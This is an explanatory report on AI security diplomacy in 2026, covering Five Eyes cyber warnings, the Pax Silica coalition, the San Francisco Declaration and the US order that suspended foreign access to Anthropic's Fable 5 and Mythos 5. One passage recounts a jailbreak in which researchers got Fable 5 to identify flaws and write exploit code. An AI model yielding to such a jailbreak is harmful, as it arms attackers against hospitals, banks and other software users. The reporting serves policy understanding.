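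The events of June 2026 also weaken the argument that focusing on security protects a civilian testing institute. Once the White House regarded AI's cyber capabilities as an urgent national security matter, it gave the lead to agencies with more experience of secret work, and officials restricted what CAISI could publish. The security focus may have helped to preserve government testing, but it did not keep CAISI in the central role.

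## Which small groups handle AI security, and who belongs to them?

President Trump put the NSA, CISA and the Treasury in charge of the classified cyber tests. The NSA and CISA also represent the United States in the cyber work of the Five Eyes, an alliance that has had the same five members for about seventy years. The other main group is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. It had 26 member countries by late October 2026. Members of both groups talk about trust and shared interests, but they choose their partners for different reasons.

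### The Five Eyes cyber agencies

The Five Eyes began with signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and breaking codes. Britain and the United States did this together during the Second World War and agreed in 1946 to keep sharing the results. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next ten years. The members now cooperate on cyber security too, partly because agencies that break into foreign networks also know how to protect their own.

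The alliance deals with AI at two levels. Heads of cyber agencies give technical warnings and advice, while interior and security ministers discuss policy.

On 22 June 2026, six agency heads jointly warned business leaders about frontier models in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected the models to exceed industry's expectations and to transform both cyberattacks and defences. They put the timeline at months rather than years.

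Much of their concern is about speed. When a software company finds a flaw in its product, it sends customers a fix, called a patch. Attackers can study the patch to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not installed it. AI speeds up the attackers' work, so a hospital that still installs patches once a month is in more danger than it used to be. The agency heads also warned of more zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched.

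They told organisations to install patches faster, disconnect systems that do not need to be online, deal with software that no longer receives support, limit who can use critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but said it had become urgent to act on it. They also urged organisations to use AI themselves to find weaknesses and spot unusual behaviour.

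A power company in Brazil can follow this advice as easily as one in Canada. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the agency heads named no model and gave no test results, so a company deciding how much to spend on new defences has to take "months" on trust.

The Five Eyes agencies' work on AI security is closely tied to intelligence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* shows that five of its six signatories belong to signals intelligence agencies: the Australian Signals Directorate, Canada's Communications Security Establishment, New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau, Britain's GCHQ and the NSA. The sixth, CISA, mainly protects civilian networks.

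Cyber agencies from all five countries had already published guidance in April 2024 on deploying AI systems developed by another organisation. It covered the security of the AI systems themselves, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, whereas the 2026 statement is mainly about attackers who use AI against other targets.

### The interior and security ministers

The Five Country Ministerial brings together the ministers responsible for home affairs, policing and domestic security in the Five Eyes countries. They issue a communiqué after each meeting, and the last three show how much their interest in AI has changed.

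The Five Country Ministerial (2024) communiqué lists AI first among seven topics. The ministers worried that AI would help people produce malware and four kinds of harmful content: disinformation, extremist material, fake pornography and images of child sexual abuse. They also mentioned weaknesses "both to and from AI systems" and wanted their shared values to shape international standards, but they did not discuss frontier models as a separate problem.

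The ministers met again a year later, in London on 8 and 9 September 2025, and their communiqué no longer had a section on AI. The communiqué (Five Country Ministerial, 2025) is mostly about migration, drugs, child abuse, terrorism and foreign interference. It mentions AI as a way to make migration systems more efficient, a source of abuse images, and a technology that could help both terrorists and the agencies pursuing them.

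The ministers did not explain the change. They may have had other priorities, since immigration took up much of the communiqué. Britain and the United States had both given their testing institutes a stronger security focus earlier that year, so the ministers' governments were still interested in AI and national security. A communiqué also may not cover everything ministers said in private.

The Five Country Ministerial (2026) communiqué, issued after the meeting in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, again had a separate section on AI, the last of five. The ministers reported discussing what AI models mean for national security and public safety, and which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny". They also promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" for cyber security, which the United States and its allies had disagreed about that summer.

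The question about characteristics is new in these communiqués. In 2024 the ministers asked how criminals and hostile states might use AI in general. By 2026 they were asking which models governments should examine more closely. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software on its own would be an obvious candidate, but the ministers published no list.

A common list would be useful because companies usually release a model in many countries at once, and most leading developers are American. If the five governments used different criteria, Australia might want extra tests on a model that the United States had already cleared. The United States has its own threshold under Executive Order 14409, but the Sydney communiqué does not mention it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other four governments know the threshold or can influence it.

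Larger groups have been more specific in public. The ministers at Seoul in 2024 named two risks, that AI could help with chemical or biological weapons and that it could evade human oversight. The Five Eyes ministers may well have gone into more detail in Sydney, but their communiqué mentions neither risk. It describes the danger as AI "when used by malicious actors", which leaves out loss of control.

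The ministers also shared lessons from their national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do at each stage. The officials might suppose, for instance, that a newly released model has found a serious flaw in software that hospitals use in all five countries. They would have to decide who warns the hospitals, whether to ask the developer to withdraw the model, and how much to tell the public before a patch is ready. They can discover that two departments each expected the other to act, or that nobody has the developer's emergency number.

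Each country ran its own exercises, and the ministers later compared the results. Separate exercises are easier to arrange than a joint one, but they cannot test how well the five governments would work together. The communiqué does not describe the scenarios or the lessons.

### Pax Silica

The name Pax Silica combines the Latin word for peace with a reference to silicon, the material in computer chips. Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026): Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration is not legally binding. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD attended as guests.

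Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs the initiative. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, he called it an economic security coalition and said that "our security is inseparable from our technological edge". Economic security means, roughly, that a country can get what its economy needs even when another country wants to prevent it. AI depends on a long chain of suppliers. Data centres need advanced chips, chip factories need specialised machines and refined minerals, and all of them need a lot of electricity. If one country controls a step that nobody else can perform, it can cut off its customers during a dispute. The United States worries most about the steps that China controls.

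Most of the founders have a strong position somewhere in this chain. Durante, an expert at the National University of Singapore, says in Fortune (2025) that Japan and South Korea anchor advanced chip manufacturing, Australia is central for critical minerals, and Israel contributes high-end AI and defence-related innovation. Britain's contribution is less physical; Durante mentions setting standards and "intelligence alignment". Durante also thinks starting small made it easier to coordinate on sensitive issues, with an "outer ring" of countries such as the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates joining the early discussions without signing.

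Most attendees are diplomats and economic officials. Helberg chaired the second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, and Japan sent a senior deputy foreign minister. Company representatives joined some sessions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”*, 2026). The UAE's delegation included the AI company G42 and the investment firm MGX. Officials can discuss factories and shipping routes with companies in the room, but discussing intelligence about a planned attack that way would be much harder.

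### How many countries have signed?

Reports from June 2026 disagree about the size of Pax Silica. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) puts the membership at 35 countries, but that is the number of governments that signed a separate document at the summit, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Signing it did not make a country a member. Bahrain's ambassador signed, but the same article says that Bahrain had not been formally admitted to Pax Silica. The joint statement also covers a different subject, committing its signatories to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI.

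The declaration itself had 24 signatory countries by the end of June. *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), a report by the news agency EFE in ABC Color, gives a total of 24 members, and the record of when each country joined supports that figure.

| When | Countries that joined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
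| January to May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Portugal | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |
| October 2026 | Paraguay | 26 |

The June row lists ten countries, the same number that the State Department announced, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Some news reports, including Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), give the number of newcomers as nine. The signings took place over several days, so the counts may cover different periods.

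The table leaves out the EU, although the European Commission signed on its behalf in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The State Department appears to leave it out too, since it called Paraguay "the 26th signatory" on 23 October (Prokerala, *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact*, 2026). Including the EU gives 27. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after the June summit, but Taiwan takes part without having signed, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

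### Members from outside the traditional alliances

Several members of Pax Silica have no close military alliance with the United States. India has long avoided formal alliances. Kazakhstan belongs to a military alliance led by Russia, and both Kazakhstan and Singapore have joined the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Joining Pax Silica evidently does not require a country to break with China or Russia.

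These countries usually have something specific to offer. When Paraguay signed, the two governments agreed to explore using its minerals and abundant hydroelectric power for AI infrastructure in the Americas, although Prokerala notes that they named no projects and committed no money. Panama has its canal, and Bean describes a pilot project there to improve ports, customs and shipping, which the United States wants to extend to other countries. Tracking cargo in real time would speed up trade and could help officials notice when someone diverts AI chips to a prohibited buyer.

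The UAE offers capital and sites for data centres, but American officials need to be confident that the chips it imports will stay where they are supposed to be. In February 2026, G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where the American chips in its data centres are, who controls them, and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News describes this as a possible model for other members. If the system were reliable, the United States could supply a partner with which it lacks the decades of intelligence sharing it has with the rest of the Five Eyes. This would still depend on G42 installing the system honestly and on someone acting when it showed a problem.

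Bean, who supports the initiative, writes that critics find it unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it has so far produced few tangible outcomes apart from the joint statement. The United States negotiates many of the projects separately with each partner, which lets it use each country's strengths but gives members less reason to cooperate with one another. Bean also warns that the approach will suffer if partners see no clear benefit.

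### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers a subject closer to traditional security. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's aim as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

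These are the first ten countries to join Pax Silica. None of the countries that joined from March onwards was among the first signatories, though the State Department expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign later that week. As membership grew, it may have become more useful to begin sensitive work with fewer countries. The order may also just reflect who was ready to sign first.

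The declaration covers far more than AI models. *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that draws on the State Department's announcement, explains that "sensitive technology" includes software, materials and technical knowledge, along with the components, raw materials and manufacturing methods needed to produce them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, transport, communications, energy systems and digital platforms. The signatories connect economic security directly to national security and agreed to work together against economic coercion, supply disruptions, and what they call non-market policies and practices.

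The State Department's plan has five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in critical industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- a supply-chain security centre
- technology security and resilience.

The first two groups mainly promote AI, while the last two are the most likely to deal with theft and illegal exports. Suppose a company in Japan is about to sell a component for chipmaking machines to a trader in another country, who plans to pass it on to a buyer that Japan has barred. If Singapore has already caught the trader, a warning from its officials could stop the sale. The governments would need to exchange names and commercial details, but not necessarily intelligence about how they found out.

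The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Each government therefore keeps its own export rules and can go on selling to China if it wants to. The broad definitions also have a drawback, because if ports and power stations count as part of AI security, a government can defend almost any subsidy or trade barrier as a security measure. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily made a similar criticism in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accusing the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

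### The groups compared

The table adds the G7 and NATO, whose members argued in 2026 about access to restricted American models.

| Group | Members | Who attends | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | Agency heads and specialists | AI-assisted cyberattacks; protecting AI systems | Public warnings and guidance |
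| Five Country Ministerial | The same five | Interior and security ministers | Misuse of AI; which models need more scrutiny | Communiqués |
| Pax Silica | 26 countries and the EU | Diplomats and economic officials, with companies at some sessions | Supply of chips, minerals and energy | Non-binding declaration; separate projects |
| San Francisco signatories | Ten Pax Silica members at the first signing | Officials from Pax Silica governments | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure | Declaration; five planned working groups |
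| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States, with the EU | Leaders and ministers | Supply chains, incidents and AI infrastructure | Voluntary code of conduct for developers (2023) |
| NATO | 32 countries in Europe and North America | Leaders, foreign and defence ministers | Military use of AI | AI strategy (2021, revised in 2024) |

Only the United Kingdom and the United States belong to all six groups. Canada is in both Five Eyes groups, the G7 and NATO but has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Japan is in the G7 and Pax Silica but in neither Five Eyes group.

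The public Five Eyes texts from 2026 cover cyberattacks and other deliberate misuse, and Pax Silica's public documents cover supply and theft. None of them mentions biological weapons made with AI help, or loss of control over AI. Officials may discuss these dangers privately, and the testing institutes work on them. But a government worried about either one would not learn from these documents which small group is responsible for it.

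### What does "like-minded" mean in practice?

The Five Eyes partners trust each other with secrets. The ministers in Sydney referred to "our shared history of trust and cooperation", which a newcomer lacks. Intelligence agencies need confidence that a partner will protect their sources for decades, whoever wins its elections. Japan and Germany are close American allies with capable security agencies, but neither is a member. A country cannot qualify for membership by signing a declaration, and the alliance has no public application procedure.

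Pax Silica works more like a business partnership. Helberg's description of its members as "capable partners" is more accurate than the Japanese foreign ministry's "like-minded countries". He told his Hudson Institute audience that the United States was talking to countries with "unique capabilities" and would design working groups around each partner's expertise. If members had been chosen because they could be trusted with secrets, Canada and New Zealand would have been among the first to join, and Kazakhstan would probably not be a member.

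A country's place in the supply chain does not explain every case, however. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips but has not signed, perhaps mainly because of its disputed diplomatic status. Canada has large mineral reserves, and Bean lists its absence, along with Mexico's, among the criticisms of the initiative. An early commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, called the criteria for taking part unclear, even though most of the founders controlled an important step in AI production. Having something valuable to offer seems to help a country get in, but the United States also has political reasons for its choices, which it has not published.

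Intelligence partnerships and supply-chain partnerships give their members different things. New Zealand's cyber agency helps write the Five Eyes warnings, but the country has no seat in Pax Silica, where members discuss chip supplies. Kazakhstan has a seat in Pax Silica but no right to what the Five Eyes know about a dangerous model. Similarly, the United States might sell the UAE thousands of advanced chips, because it can check where they are, without sharing what the NSA found when testing the latest models.

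## Which allies get access to American frontier models?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of the world's most capable AI models, with no exception for citizens of allied countries. The dispute that followed tested how much membership of a like-minded group helps a country get access. At the G7 summit, delegates discussed a trusted partners scheme to restore access for selected allies, but no government appears to have published its terms. Even Britain, which belongs to the Five Eyes, the G7, NATO and Pax Silica, temporarily lost early access to new American models that autumn.

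### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic had already chosen to limit access to such models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations for defensive use. This programme is called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar one called Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, explains that until July the two companies decided which businesses and agencies took part, and that they often included major customers.

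Allies were already asking for more access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions international partners in Glasswing but does not name them. Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the EU wanted access to study what the model might do, and that no European bank had access in mid-June. An alliance between governments did not entitle banks to use a private company's model.

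On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

### The order of 12 June

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic would now need a licence before it gave either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

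The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent status, organisations incorporated abroad, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, attributed the order to a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, it found that they could identify the same flaws. If so, withdrawing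 Fable 5 kept little from attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, although it also reported that government researchers at CAISI considered the model's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The legal basis was unusual too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to the whole world. It also questions whether using a model counts as an export. A user in Paris sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. US rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

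The department could answer that access sometimes does transfer technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The argument matters to allies because, if access is an export, the US government can require a licence for foreign use of any American model it considers sensitive enough. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

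Few people in the US government seem to have examined the order before Lutnick sent it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How the models came back

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter, which also cleared the listed organisations' foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covers more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. A German bank therefore could not use Mythos 5, even though a German engineer at one of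 the listed companies could.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

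Bove describes this as a return to the position before the order. That is true of Fable 5 but not quite of Mythos 5, which was restored only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government about its other American and foreign Glasswing partners. The end of the export controls changed little for those partners, because Anthropic was still waiting for the government's agreement.

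### The G7 summit at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. Lutnick was there with President Trump. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that delegates had raised the idea of a trusted partners scheme with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner. The scheme would give a limited number of partners access to restricted US models and exempt them from the ban on foreigners. One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

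Access would depend heavily on whether the partners were countries or companies. If Germany were the partner, its government could presumably decide which hospitals, banks and agencies needed the model most. If individual companies were the partners, American officials or the developer could admit Germany's largest bank and leave out the agency responsible for protecting German networks. The accounts from Évian do not say who would have chosen the partners or by what criteria.

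On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with about a dozen AI executives, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The French hosts also invited the heads of smaller companies so that every G7 country had a company represented. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) takes the guest list as a sign that the other members wanted their own AI industries as well as access to American products.

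European leaders argued publicly for access. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that American and European financial systems are interconnected, so it was in the two sides' "mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the technology should be available to all countries, The National reported. President Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). He wanted the countries' security agencies to begin by cooperating directly. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched access on and off.

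Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced no binding commitments. Altman's proposal is better documented because he made it in a speech. He wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and give countries a place to cooperate.

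The two proposals differ mainly in who would be in charge. American officials might share more with a coalition led by Washington, since they would keep control of the membership. But the other members would depend on the government that had just cut them off. Altman's forum would suit countries that distrust American leadership, though it is harder to see why the United States would entrust its most sensitive models to it. Both companies behind the coalition sell to customers abroad and would benefit from steadier rules. Amodei's company had also asked, in its statement of 12 June, for a process set out in law for the US government to block unsafe releases.

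### What did the leaders agree in writing?

The official texts give much less detail than the press reports. In his closing remarks, Macron listed nine statements that the leaders adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking (Macron 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). None is devoted to frontier AI or access to it.

Frontier AI appears in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, including for the financial sector, asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged their cyber security agencies to talk more. They did not mention Anthropic, the export controls or trusted partners. The G7 (2026) declaration by digital ministers on 29 May, two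 weeks before the order, had already named cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons as possible misuses of AI, but it also contained no plan for access.

Macron went further, telling reporters that participants had agreed to build a platform through which "a number of democracies" would set common standards and share what they learned about security risks. He said ministers would meet in September to finalise it. This was the host's account, not a joint text. A platform for exchanging information would be less than European leaders had asked for, since a government can learn that a model is dangerous without being allowed to use it.

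| What happened at Évian | Who reported it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders asked finance officials and cyber experts to do more work on frontier AI | G7 leaders' statement | Agreed text |
| Democracies would build a platform for standards and security | Macron | Host's public remarks |
| European leaders asked for access | Von der Leyen, Merz and Macron | Public remarks |
| Delegates discussed trusted partners with Lutnick | Three diplomatic sources, to Reuters | Unnamed sources |
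| Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition | Two people, to CNBC | Unnamed sources |

The unnamed sources are fairly credible about the discussions. One of them correctly told Reuters that no statement on trusted partners would follow, and Macron confirmed that he had pressed the United States for access. However, officials often describe an idea to journalists while still trying to win support for it, so these reports are weak evidence that Washington had accepted the scheme.

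Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) suggests that the text was thin because France had kept certain subjects off the agenda. These were subjects on which the United States would not engage or would take a position the others could not accept, including broad rules for digital technology. In any case, access to American models was Washington's decision, and the other six could not obtain it by signing a declaration.

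### From Ankara to October

Two days before NATO leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc, drawing on a report in Politico, wrote that European allies were frustrated by Washington's changes of course but that the official programme would barely mention the subject, which was being argued about in private. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, said publicly that AI was changing the threats NATO faces and that the alliance had to adapt. She argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries, provided they moved first. Using those capabilities depends on access, which NATO as an organisation could not provide.

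The US government took more control over who received new models. In mid-July two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and other organisations could use them. A White House official replied that it did not provide approvals for private companies' releases. That is hard to reconcile with what Lutnick wrote two weeks earlier, that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as GovCon Wire reported. OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and companies that want to stay on good terms with their government may treat such a request much like an order.

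In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and said that only a set of American organisations could use it. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was looser in June, when the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

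On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, and that American developers could again give the institute new models before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, adds that neither company immediately commented, nor did the White House. The change allows developers to share models but does not oblige them to. It also concerns testing by a government institute, and does not give British hospitals or banks the right to use Mythos on their own software.

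The G7's digital ministers returned to the subject on 20 October, in an online meeting to follow up on Évian. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the French chair's statement. Ministers wanted G7 members to coordinate how they identify and share information about risks and incidents involving frontier models. The risks included unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, which the Five Eyes texts of the same year leave out.

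According to the chair, the G7 has a "unique role" as a place for like-minded countries to coordinate on the security of frontier models. Four G7 groups, in the digital, cyber security, finance and foreign affairs tracks, already deal with parts of the subject. Ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to connect them but did not decide to create one. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea attended the same meeting, but only for a session on protecting young people online. South Korea was therefore absent from the G7's discussion of frontier models, even though it had been in the small group at Bletchley and belongs to the International Network of testing institutes.

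### Was the trusted partners scheme ever set up?

Public evidence indicates that the White House runs a trusted partner programme for companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported in September that members get advanced models before the public does, and that the rules were unclear to people outside the administration. No published document sets up an arrangement between governments based on the idea that diplomats described at Évian. Part of the confusion arises because American officials use "trusted partner" to mean several things.

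| Where "trusted partners" appears | Who the partners are | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Organisations that the government and the developer select together | Voluntary early access, to protect critical infrastructure |
| Diplomats' accounts from Évian, 15–17 June | Foreign countries or companies | No published agreement |
| Lutnick's letter, 26 June | More than 100 US companies and agencies | Access to Mythos 5 |
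| White House programme, September | Companies | In operation, with unclear criteria |

Nine days after the summit, Lutnick used the phrase for a list of organisations that were reportedly all American. By late October, in broad terms, anyone in an allied country could buy access to Fable 5, subject to its safeguards and to Lutnick's right to bring back the controls. The British institute could again receive unreleased models. Foreign partners' access to models like Mythos depended on what Anthropic could arrange with the US government. In September the company had said it was trying to widen access "as quickly as possible".

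### The American case for restriction

The senior official who defended the September request said it was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. This addresses a real danger. According to Stanciuc, Mythos found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours during a government test. If dozens of foreign organisations received the same model on the same day, a careless employee or a spy in any one of them could expose unrepaired systems to attack.

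American officials also feared that military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons, a comparison that supports strict control. Unlike a nuclear weapon, however, a model like Mythos can help another country repair its own defences by finding and fixing flaws in its power stations.

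These reasons are stronger for Mythos than for Fable 5, whose safeguards block most requests of this kind. They also support a head start better than an indefinite ban. Once American agencies have fixed the worst flaws in their own systems, there is less reason to keep Mythos from Britain or Germany. Keeping an advantage may then matter more, since Stanciuc reports that US agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence.

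### The allies' case that it weakens their defences

The main problem for European governments is timing. Attackers will eventually obtain similar capabilities from a leak, a jailbreak or a rival's model, and organisations that have not yet searched their own software for vulnerabilities will be the easiest targets. In the same month that Washington withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Five Eyes cyber agencies advised organisations to use AI to find their weaknesses. European banks had particular reason to worry, because experts expected Mythos to make attacks on banks' systems much more effective. An attack on a large European bank could also spread to American banks, which was von der Leyen's point about interconnected finance.

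American restrictions do less harm where allies use the same software as Americans. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows and issues a patch, a hospital in Lyon can install it too. But the hospital may also run patient records software from a small French company, which nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine. The public statements from Évian contain no estimate of how many such systems went unchecked, so the damage to allied defences is plausible but hard to measure.

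Allies also object to the uncertainty of their access. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the June order showed how countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that countries needed to diversify. Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, and Macron promised more money for French AI companies.

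For now, this gives allies little bargaining power. Critics quoted in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) say Europe remains years behind its American rivals, so a bank in Frankfurt that loses access to Mythos cannot simply switch to a European equivalent. Allies may find it easier to get access for testing than for everyday use. A testing institute needs a new model for a few weeks and can keep it in a secure setting, while a bank would need it continuously and for many employees. An ally could then know how dangerous a new model is to its banks and hospitals but still be unable to use the model to protect them.

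## How is secret information about AI shared between states?

Governments use procedures much older than AI to control what they share with allies about dangerous models. They classify each secret by the harm its release would do, vet the people who may see it, and sign agreements on how foreign partners must protect it. AI complicates these procedures because private companies own many of the secrets.

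### Levels, clearances and agreements

Governments classify information by giving it a level that determines how people must store and share it. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), American officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Britain also has three levels, but the lowest, Official, covers most everyday government work. Because the scales differ, the two governments have to agree on how each will treat a level the other lacks.

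A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Officials first check things such as the person's criminal record, debts and foreign contacts. People with clearance may see secret information only if they need it for their job, so a cleared tax inspector may not read about tests for biological weapons. Many AI specialists work for companies or universities and have no clearance. Japan passed a law in 2024 that lets company employees obtain clearance for secrets about economic security, partly to make it easier to work with allies.

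Two governments that want to share secrets regularly normally sign an information-security agreement. It typically lists which of their classification levels correspond, requires the recipient to protect the material as carefully as its own, limits how the recipient may use it, and requires the recipient to report leaks. It does not oblige either side to share anything.

Two friendly states may have no agreement on sharing secrets. Japan and South Korea are both American allies, but they signed one only in 2016. For the previous two years, they exchanged secrets about North Korea's weapons through the United States. In 2019, during a trade dispute, South Korea announced that it would end the agreement, but it reversed the decision hours before the agreement would have lapsed. Both countries were in the small group at Bletchley, whose members could discuss testing without a common system for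 handling secrets.

### Originator control

Under originator control, a state may pass on secret information only with the consent of the state that supplied it. Suppose the United States tells Britain that a model can break into a type of industrial equipment, and British officials know that German factories use that equipment. They must ask the United States before they warn Germany. If British testers had made the same finding independently, Britain could share it freely, but it might have trouble convincing the Americans that the finding was its own.

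Without this rule, a government that shared a secret with one partner would in effect share it with all of that partner's allies. American agencies often decide in advance who may receive a document by marking it with the permitted countries, or with "NOFORN", which means no foreigner may see it.

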